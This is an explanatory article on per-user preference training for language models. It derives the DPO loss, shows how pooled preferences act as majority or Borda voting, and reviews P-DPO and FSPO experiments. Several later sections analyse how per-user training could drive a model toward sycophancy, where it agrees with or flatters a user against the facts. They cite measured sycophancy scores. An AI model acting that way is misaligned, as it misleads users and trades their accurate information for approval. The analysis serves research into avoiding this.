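# Personalising language models with per-user preference pairs: direct preference optimisation and the risk of reinforcing user biases

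## Preference pairs, DPO and what pooling users' preferences does

A large language model first learns to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on written examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, if someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, the model might produce a three-line answer and a full page on the chemistry of tannins, and a rater might choose the three-line answer. Most public datasets record the choice without the rater's identity.

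A per-user preference pair also records whose preference it expresses, so a developer can train one model to give short answers to users who like them and detailed answers to users who want them. This is useful because people's preferences differ, but the worry is that some of what they like is not good for them. If a user tends to choose the response that agrees with them, a model trained on those choices will learn to agree.

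Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for something else. Researchers' working definitions vary a good deal, so two experiments can both report sycophancy without having measured the same thing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, which is responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted different behaviour, such as taking the user's side in a personal conflict or backing political views the user already held.

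A filter bubble is a state in which a system shows a person mostly what fits their existing views and tastes. The activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase around 2010, with personalised search results and news feeds in mind. People often use it interchangeably with "echo chamber", but *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) distinguishes echo chambers, which arise when users reinforce their own interests, from filter bubbles, which arise when the system narrows what it offers.

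### Where the pairs come from

Standard practice pools preference pairs from many people and trains on them with no record of who preferred what. Often no person chose the preferred response. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes building more than 100,000 pairs. For writing tasks, a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses as people would) rated the model's own attempts. For safety, the chosen response was a refusal the model had written under a special system prompt. Data for training on individual preferences is scarce. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes MultiPref, which has 227 annotators and four judging each comparison, as one of the few public datasets that keep annotator identities.

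Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as the key methods of current post-training. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Its mathematics determines what it does when people disagree.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built the method from two older ingredients. One is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

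$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

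The other ingredient is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that DPO simplifies. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to score well on it while staying close to where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

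The symbol $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a fixed copy that is normally the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. Beta sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward scores are accurate only on text similar to the reward model's training data, and that without a penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

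This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the model's responses, of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Divide by $-\beta$ and the task becomes minimising the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution; it just doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Nothing in $Z(x)$ depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the minimum lies where $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$:

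$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over beta, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. $Z(x)$ can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) has $32{,}000^L$ possible responses of length $L$, which is too many to add up.

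Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability it implies for the choice the rater made, average over all the pairs, and the result is the DPO loss:

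$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen response (it won) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (it lost). Each term of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is that response's implicit reward.

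For example, suppose that beta is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-probability of a pair's chosen response is 2 nats higher than under the reference model, and that of the rejected response is 1 nat lower. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was and the rejected one about 0.37 times.) The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin between them is 0.3. The modelled probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is then $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574=0.554$. Before training, the model was identical to the reference model, so the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.693.

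In further training, the pair's gradient is weighted by $\beta(1-0.574)$, or about 0.043. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get a larger weight, and when Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the margin, so it is also 0.554 if the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one's by 4.

Beta determines how far the model must move to express a given preference. A modelled probability of 90% needs a margin of about 2.2, which means moving the two responses 4.4 nats apart at a beta of 0.5, and 22 nats apart at 0.1. A small beta therefore constrains the model only loosely. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* also uses 0.1. Papers can report either beta or its reciprocal, so the convention is worth checking.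 *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal, so its DPO runs at betas from 2 down to 0.05 are listed as 0.5 up to 20, and a larger number means more pressure from the preferences.

### Pooling as a vote

Suppose $n$ people label the same pair and disagree, with $k$ choosing $y_1$. Let $s$ be the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of the other answer. The pair adds $-k\log\sigma(s)-(n-k)\log\sigma(-s)$ to the loss, and setting the slope to zero gives $\sigma(s)=k/n$. If 70 people out of 100 chose the short answer, the best-fitting model predicts a 70% probability that the short answer is preferred, and it makes the same prediction for every user, including the 30 who chose the long one.

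Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove this as Lemma 3.2 in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* and describe it as majority voting. Strictly speaking, the fitted number is a vote share, and the 30% can still be read off it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many deployments lose this information, because they replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training and treat the minority's votes as noise.

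Lemma 3.3 describes how pooling preferences distributes error between groups. If a majority group makes up a share $q$ of the population and prefers $y_1$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{maj}}$, while the minority prefers it with probability $p_{\mathrm{min}}$, the pooled probability is the weighted average $q\,p_{\mathrm{maj}}+(1-q)\,p_{\mathrm{min}}$. This differs from the minority's true preference by $q$ times the gap between the groups, and from the majority's by $1-q$ times that gap. For a given gap, the minority's error therefore grows with the majority's share. For example, if a 70% majority prefers the short answer 90% of the time and the minority prefers it 20% of the time, the pooled probability is 0.69, which is off by 0.21 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority.

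Li and colleagues also measured the effect. They took Reddit summaries labelled by the ten most active annotators and simulated a conflict in which seven annotators always preferred the longer summary of a pair and three always preferred the shorter. Then they ran ordinary DPO on the pooled data and checked how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs the way a given annotator would. It did so 74.8% of the time for the majority and 25.1% for the minority, well below the 50% expected by chance. The simulation builds in much of this result, because the groups want exactly opposite things. Any accuracy gained for one group is lost for the other, and the two figures add up to almost exactly 100%. Real disagreements are seldom so completely opposed. The majority's figure may be more interesting, since a model that simply ignored the minority should have done better than 75%.

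Pooling works like majority voting when there are only two candidate responses. With more than two, each response still has only one score, so the scores have to compromise across pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. For example, suppose 60 people rank a blunt answer first, the same answer with one caveat second and a heavily hedged answer last, while 40 rank the caveated answer first, the hedged one second and the blunt one last. Sixty percent prefer the blunt answer to the caveated one. But against a random one of its two rivals, the blunt answer wins 60% of the time and the caveated answer 70%, so the caveated answer gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability,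 and they repeat the classic complaint that this can reward blandness. A minority can therefore do tolerably well out of pooling if the candidates include an acceptable compromise, but not if there are only two responses.

### How a majority takes nearly everything

So far this is about what the model learns of people's preferences. What it then writes is much more lopsided. Let a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. By the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing the optimal probability of $y_1$ by that of $y_2$ removes $Z(x)$ once more and leaves

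$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the odds are $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. For a 70% majority, $p/(1-p)$ is $7/3$. At a beta of 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. The table gives the probability that the optimal model produces the majority's response rather than the other one, for majorities of several sizes.

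| Share who prefer the response | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result. They put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, which gives an exponent between 10 and 100. The effect already appears in the pair worked by hand earlier, whose two responses have moved 3 nats apart. If they started equally likely, the chosen response is now about 20 times as likely as the other, although the modelled preference for it is only 57.4%.

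The formula describes an optimum, and a training run may stop well short of it. It also assumes that the reference model gives both responses equal probability, which is rare for whole responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of responses from two models before preference training. They found that the model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because a response's probability shrinks so quickly with its length. This starting bias multiplies the final odds. If the reference model favours the minority's response by 100 to 1, a 70% majority at beta 0.1 still leaves the majority's response favoured by about 48 to 1. If it favours the minority's response by 10,000 to 1, that response remains more likely after training.

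Evidence from trained models is consistent with the algebra. Slocum and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write very short stories about a doctor and a relative, and the same name for the doctor kept recurring. Variety rose when they changed the objective so that they could reward it separately from closeness to the reference model, which gives some support to their view that the penalty term causes the repetition.

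Whether exaggerating the majority preference is a fault depends on why people disagree. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which nobody wants a model to assert in half of its answers. Exaggerating the majority also helps when labelling is sloppy. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this may be random error. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a disagreement that is hard to call error, in which 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal pooled model would be direct 98% of the time.

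A developer cannot tell from pooled pairs which kind of disagreement they reflect. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, with one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks exactly like one split evenly between strong opposing camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them. The data must then record which comparisons came from the same person, and this seems the best technical argument for keeping the user's identity in the data.

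Making the pooled model more even-handed can reduce how often users get the response they prefer. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues propose objectives whose optimum reproduces the population's proportions, so that a 70/30 split in preferences gives a 70/30 split in responses. Users in the majority then get the response they prefer 70% of the time and users in the minority 30% of the time, an average of 58% across all users. The collapsed model, which always gives the majority's response, achieves an average of 70%. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants of DPO that minimise the loss for the worst-off group. These are fairer, but a single policy without information about the user still has to give everyone the same mixture of responses, so it cannot fully satisfy both groups.

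### Training on preferences, or describing them in the prompt

A model can be told who the user is in two broad ways. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user, and sort methods by when $u$ comes in. Personalisation by training changes the model's parameters. A developer might train a separate set of numbers for each user (a user embedding), or train a single model to adapt to whatever user description it receives. Personalisation by prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and places a user profile, a short text about the person, before the question.

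One person rarely supplies enough choices to train on, so training methods borrow from other users with similar tastes, which brings back a little of the pooling they were meant to avoid. A profile needs no training, but it has to fit into the prompt, and it goes out of date as the person changes. Training and profiles can also be combined, since a model can learn during training how to use the profiles it will later meet in prompts.

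A user profile can change how readily a model agrees with someone even if the model was never trained on that person's choices. Most experiments on sycophancy and filter bubbles have used such profiles or training on pooled pairs, and their results may not carry over to a model trained on per-user pairs.

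## P-DPO: one model with a learned representation of each user

Li and colleagues, who proved the majority-voting result for pooled pairs, also proposed a way to avoid it. Their method, P-DPO (personalised direct preference optimisation), trains a single language model for everyone and gives it a user embedding as an extra input. Each user's embedding is a small block of numbers that training adjusts until the model's responses fit that user's choices.

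### What the model receives

Each training example contains the usual prompt, chosen response and rejected response, plus text about the user and a user identifier. The text might give the user's age or their own account of what they want from an AI, and it may be empty. The identifier is a number from 1 to $m$ for $m$ users, with 0 reserved for users who were not in the training data. A record might contain the question about the wine stain, the three-line answer as chosen, the page on tannins as rejected, the words "retired, likes plain English", and user number 212.

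A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model). P-DPO converts the text about the user in the same way, and Li and colleagues call the result the explicit embedding. The implicit embedding depends only on the user identifier. It is a block of vectors, ten in most of their experiments, that are the same size as token vectors but correspond to no words. Researchers call such vectors soft tokens, and they call adding them to the input soft prompting. The model processes the implicit vectors first, then the explicit ones, then the prompt.

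The implicit embedding is meant to capture preferences that people don't write down. For example, someone who always picks the answer with a worked example may never have noticed the habit, but their preference pairs still show it.

Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers come to about 41,000 numbers per user, far too many to learn from one person's few dozen choices. Li and colleagues therefore tried two designs in which users share information. In the individual design, user $i$ has the embedding

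$$e_i=e_0+o_i$$

where $e_0$ is a generic embedding common to everybody and $o_i$ is that user's own offset from it. In the cluster design, the model learns $K$ shared blocks $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and each user has only a set of weights for mixing them:

$$e_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,v_k$$

A user with only one nonzero weight belongs to a single cluster, but most users will be mixtures of clusters. For 1,500 users, the individual design needs about 61 million numbers. The cluster design with ten clusters needs about 425,000, only ten of which are specific to any one user. However, it can't represent a user whose tastes are not some mixture of the shared blocks.

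### The loss

P-DPO applies the DPO loss to every pair twice, once with the user's identifier and once with the identifier set to 0. Write $u$ for the text about the user and $M(i)$ for the margin between the two implicit rewards when the model receives identifier $i$:

$$M(i)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,u,i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,u,i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

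The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(M(i))+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(M(0))\big]$$

The reference model receives only the prompt. The user-specific term, in $M(i)$, fits the choices of user $i$. The user-agnostic term, in $M(0)$, uses the same identifier for everyone's pairs, so it amounts to ordinary DPO on pooled pairs. Training updates the language model and the embeddings together.

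Suppose two users disagree about the same pair. In the user-agnostic term their preferences cancel, and the margin that minimises the loss is 0. In the user-specific term each user has their own margin, so both preferences can be fitted. If the margin in favour of each user's own choice reaches 2.2, the loss at an alpha of 0.5 is $0.5\times0.105+0.5\times0.693$, or about 0.40, of which the user-agnostic term contributes about 0.35.

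Alpha sets the balance between the terms. At 0 the method reduces to pooled DPO, and at 1 the user-agnostic term disappears. Li and colleagues used 0.5. When they tried 1 on a summarising task, the model ranked pairs correctly slightly more often for users in the training data (93.5% against 91.0%), but its accuracy for new users fluctuated widely during training, probably because at an alpha of 1 the model is never trained with the generic embedding alone.

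A user who was not in the training data receives $e_0$. If they supply some text about themselves, the model also uses it. Otherwise they get roughly what pooled DPO would have given them, which Li and colleagues regard as the best a model can do with no information about the user. A new user's own choices have no effect until someone trains the model on those choices.

### Three tests with simulated judges

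In the summarising task, seven simulated workers always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter. The posts come from TL;DR, a collection of about three million Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) filtered it to posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and collected comparisons from paid workers. Li and colleagues trained on 23,299 of these comparisons and gave the model no text about the workers, so it had to learn their length preferences from the pairs.

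P-DPO with individual offsets ranked held-out pairs correctly 89% of the time for the majority and 94% for the minority, compared with 75% and 25% for ordinary DPO. For workers absent from training, both methods scored 55%. Neither could have done very well on these workers, because 36% of their comparisons followed the opposite rule from the rest.

A single soft token did almost as well as ten (89% overall against 91%), probably because there was only one thing to learn about each worker. Although there were exactly two kinds of worker, two clusters gave only 73% overall and 51% for the minority, while five clusters gave 91% overall. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater flexibility of more clusters. But two clusters are enough to represent two kinds of worker, so the problem was more likely in training, where accuracy rose slowly and varied widely among the three minority workers.

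The next test used P-SOUPS, a dataset from *Personalized Soups* (2023). It has six preference profiles in three opposed pairs, and GPT-4 chose between responses using a one-sentence description of each profile. Li and colleagues treated each profile as a user with 8,000 to 9,500 comparisons, and did not give P-DPO the descriptions. GPT-4 then used each profile's description to compare responses to 50 new instructions. The table gives P-DPO's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, against the same model before preference training, against ordinary DPO, and against the model before preference training with the description in its prompt.

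| Preference profile | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Description in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a young child | 92% | 96% | 73% |
| Only a PhD student could follow | 86% | 87% | 74% |
| Concise | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Very informative | 60% | 63% | 48% |
| Friendly and funny | 96% | 100% | 59% |
| Unfriendly | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Average | 89% | 91% | 70% |

P-DPO beat ordinary DPO at least as easily as it beat the model with no preference training. The opposed profiles had nearly equal numbers of comparisons, so their preferences mostly cancelled out when pooled, and ordinary DPO barely changed the model. P-DPO's smallest advantage was on the "very informative" profile, perhaps because the starting model already wrote that way.

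The 70% average against a model with the description in its prompt is more impressive, since Li and colleagues had treated that model as the ideal. But the result may be due as much to how poorly a seven-billion-parameter model follows a one-line description as to P-DPO itself. GPT-4 also both labelled the training data and judged the results, so P-DPO had trained on thousands of examples of its judge's preferences. The training used 8,000 comparisons, more than any real user would provide.

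Their third dataset, PRISM, comes from 1,500 real people from 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was collected. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then typed an opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, rating two new replies from it at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations, about five per person.

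Li and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs and trained Llama 3 8B on them. Both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received the participants' survey text, so the comparison tested whether the implicit embedding adds anything to that text. GPT-4o acted as each user and picked P-DPO's response over ordinary DPO's in 64% of comparisons when P-DPO used individual offsets, 62% with ten clusters and 66% with a hundred.

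Although PRISM is large, this evaluation used just 76 samples from 20 users. The three percentages correspond to 49, 47 and 50 wins out of 76. With a sampling error of about 11 points either way, the differences are too small to show that the cluster design works best. Ties counted as wins for both sides, which puts the break-even point above 50%. Ten of the 20 users were absent from training, so they had no implicit embedding of their own. A version of P-DPO that received no survey text won 51% on the same samples and 65% in a larger test with 70 users and 256 conversation turns. The larger test is better evidence that the embeddings carry useful information.

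### Judged by the people themselves

Two years later, Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to judge four versions of Llama. Two were Llama 3.1 8B trained on the PRISM pairs, one with P-DPO (ten clusters, no text about the user) and one with ordinary DPO. The others were the original Llama model and a Llama model with a user profile in its prompt. 530 people talked to all four models without knowing which was which.

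After seeing one reply from each model, participants picked P-DPO 31.8% of the time, ordinary DPO 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the model with the profile 17.7%. After a full conversation, they rated P-DPO 5.8 points above the original model on a 100-point scale, but only 1.5 points above ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on PRISM, and little from distinguishing between users. Participants' preferences had not obviously changed, as 92% still agreed with the description of them they had written two years before. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have more preferences in common than expected, and that if participants returned to the same topics, ordinary DPO may have learned to respond to those topics in a way that suited them.

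The poor results with user profiles are weaker evidence against using them than they seem. The models with profiles wrote shorter replies, and participants preferred longer ones. Controlling for length removed the penalty for profiles in participants' choices and rankings. Larger models probably make better use of a profile.

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the study with GPT-4o simulating each participant, which bears on how far to trust the earlier PRISM result. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o came close to the overall ordering of the four models, but it ranked ordinary DPO above P-DPO, the reverse of the human result. The judge in Li and colleagues' experiment had more information, because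 its prompt included other choices by the same user. Still, a simulated user can get small differences wrong, such as the one between P-DPO and ordinary DPO.

### The empty summaries

The accuracy figures from the summarising experiment measure how well P-DPO ranked existing summaries. Li and colleagues also had it write new summaries of 50 posts, using each worker's embedding in turn. For the seven workers who preferred longer summaries, it wrote longer ones than the model had before preference training. For the three who preferred shorter ones, it produced empty summaries, containing only the end-of-text marker, although no summary in the training data was empty.

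Li and colleagues had predicted this and call it optimal. These workers choose the shorter of two summaries with probability 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability is $\sigma$ of the reward gap, which reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite. The same holds for any two summaries of different lengths, so the shortest possible response, an empty one, has the highest reward. Li and colleagues think the model correctly extrapolated beyond its training data.

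That is right for a simulated worker who always chooses the shorter summary. But a person who likes short summaries does not want an empty one, and if they had only compared summaries of 20 and 40 words, their choices would match the simulated worker's.

Part of the explanation is how strongly DPO amplifies a consistent preference. The formula for a pooled majority also applies to one person. If the two responses start out equally likely, the odds of the first over the second after training are $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that this person prefers the first. A user who prefers one response 95% of the time has $p/(1-p)=19$. At a beta of 0.5, which Li and colleagues used for the summaries, the odds are $19^2$, or 361 to 1. At 0.1, which they used for P-SOUPS, the odds are $19^{10}$, or about six trillion to 1. As $p$ approaches 1, the odds grow without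 limit, whatever the beta. A perfectly consistent user therefore causes the model to collapse onto a single response even with the penalty in place. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same collapse for training without a penalty.

A low starting probability gives only limited protection. Suppose the reference model would write an empty summary once in a million attempts, and treat all other summaries as a single alternative. At a beta of 0.5, a user would have to prefer the empty summary 99.9% of the time for the optimal model to produce it half the time. At a beta of 0.1, 80% would be enough, because 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and $4^{10}$ is about a million.

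This does not explain how the model came to produce a response that was in none of the comparisons. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a relevant result for IPO, a relative of DPO. If the data compare only two of three possible responses, the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not limit how much probability moves to the third. The DPO loss also depends only on that ratio, so nothing in the summary pairs stopped probability from moving to the empty response. A likely reason it moved there is that the shorter summary in each pair ends sooner, so training may have raised the probability of ending at every point, including the very beginning.

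Real people are less consistent than a length rule, but a small sample can make them look just as consistent. Someone who prefers direct answers 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of choosing the direct answer in all of their first five comparisons. Their data then look the same as those of a user with $p=1$. Other people's disagreement would correct this in pooled data, but per-user data contain no such disagreement, so only the parts of the model that users share limit how extreme the estimate becomes.

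IPO (identity preference optimisation) was partly a response to this kind of overfitting. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The IPO loss has a fixed target margin of ½ between the implicit rewards, even if every label favours the same response. At a beta of 0.5, reaching that margin shifts the log-odds between the two responses by 1 nat, so if they started equally likely, the preferred one becomes only 2.7 times as likely as the other. Li and colleagues write out a personalised version of the IPO loss but report no experiments with it.

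### When the consistent preference is for agreement

Li and colleagues do not discuss sycophancy, so applying their argument to it is an inference. Suppose a user always chooses a response that takes their side over one that doesn't. By the same algebra, agreement has an infinite reward advantage for this user, and the optimal model always agrees with them. If the model extrapolates as it did with length, it may also agree more warmly than any response the user ever chose, and on subjects that none of their pairs covered. It would still predict the user's choices very accurately, so measuring that accuracy would not reveal the problem.

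A reference model that almost never agrees with false beliefs might prevent this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training on pooled preferences and find that the change in agreement with false beliefs scales with $p_1p_0$, where $p_1$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing and $p_0$ its probability of not agreeing. If $p_1$ is close to zero, so is the product, and training changes agreement very little.

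How much this helps for a single user depends on beta and on how consistently the user prefers agreement. Suppose the reference model endorses a particular false claim once in 1,000 responses, and the reward gap depends only on whether a response agrees with the user. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal model endorses the claim in 1.6% of responses for a user who prefers agreement 80% of the time, and in 27% for a user who prefers it 95% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, it endorses the claim almost always for either user.

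The effect may be weaker in practice. The simulated workers cared only about length, whereas real responses differ in many ways at once, and someone who enjoys agreement may also want correct answers. Users may also seldom see a pair in which only one response agrees with them, and agreement is harder to recognise than length. Li and colleagues' showcase example from PRISM is a user who wanted a friendly listener and wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. The response this user had originally chosen advised them to drink responsibly. P-DPO's response said that views vary and asked why they held theirs. Li and colleagues consider P-DPO's response better because it is less preachy. But it also leaves out the health advice, and a judge playing this user has little reason to mark it down for that.

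The experiment with PRISM's returning participants offers some direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation for sycophancy from 1 to 10, counting excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. The two models trained on PRISM pairs scored half a point higher than the other two, and P-DPO had the highest average of the four, at 3.09. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a participant rating 2.25 points higher, with length and the other scored traits held constant.

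Only a little of the increase seems to come from training on individuals. In a turn-by-turn comparison that controlled for the model's previous score and the user's own sycophancy, P-DPO scored 0.08 points higher than ordinary DPO. That difference is far too small to make a model always agree, but the conditions were mild, with beta at 0.5, only about five conversations from each person, and ten clusters shared by all 1,500 people. An average over 530 people could also hide larger effects on a few users whose choices had consistently favoured agreement, as the algebra predicts.

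## FSPO and persona tailoring: describing the user in the prompt during training

P-DPO cannot use a new user's choices until someone trains it on them. Another approach puts information about each user in the prompt during training, so the model learns to use such information in general. Everyone then shares the same weights, and a new user needs only a new prompt. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) includes a few of the user's own choices in the prompt. Persona tailoring uses a one-sentence description of the user, called a persona.

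### How FSPO trains a model

In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) tried the idea behind FSPO on a toy problem with three groups of simulated users and four possible responses. They trained a small neural network with a DPO loss and included the user's earlier choices in its input. The network's responses suited the user better as the number of earlier choices grew to 15, and it outperformed a blend of three networks, one for each group. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model, Llama 3.2 3B.

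One of their training pairs answers the question of what to watch on family night. The first response recommends *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*, a comedy about a boy and his foster uncle on the run in the New Zealand bush. The second recommends a documentary about trees. The simulated user, a 46-year-old journalist who likes variety and new experiences, prefers the comedy. One round of training goes like this:

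1. Pick a user at random, say the journalist.
2. Pick four or eight of her other pairs and put them in the prompt, with the question, both responses and her choice.
3. Add a question from a pair that is not in the prompt, such as the one about family night.
4. Compute the loss on her choice between the comedy and the documentary, and adjust the model's weights.

The next time training reaches the journalist, it uses a different selection of her pairs. If another simulated user prefers the documentary, the same question and responses appear with the opposite label. Only the users' other choices distinguish the two cases, so the model has to learn to use them. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks, here one per user, so that it can pick up a new one quickly.

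### The IPO loss

In the last step, Singh and colleagues mostly used IPO instead of DPO. Divide the margin between the two implicit rewards by beta and call the result $h$. It measures, in nats, how far training has moved the two responses apart. The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss is smallest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises on either side, so training reduces $h$ when it exceeds that value. The DPO loss in the same notation is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows.

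Suppose, partway through training, the comedy's log-probability has risen by 10 nats and the documentary's has fallen by 20, so $h$ is 30. At a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.049, and increasing $h$ would reduce it further. The IPO target at the same beta is 5, so IPO would bring $h$ back down.

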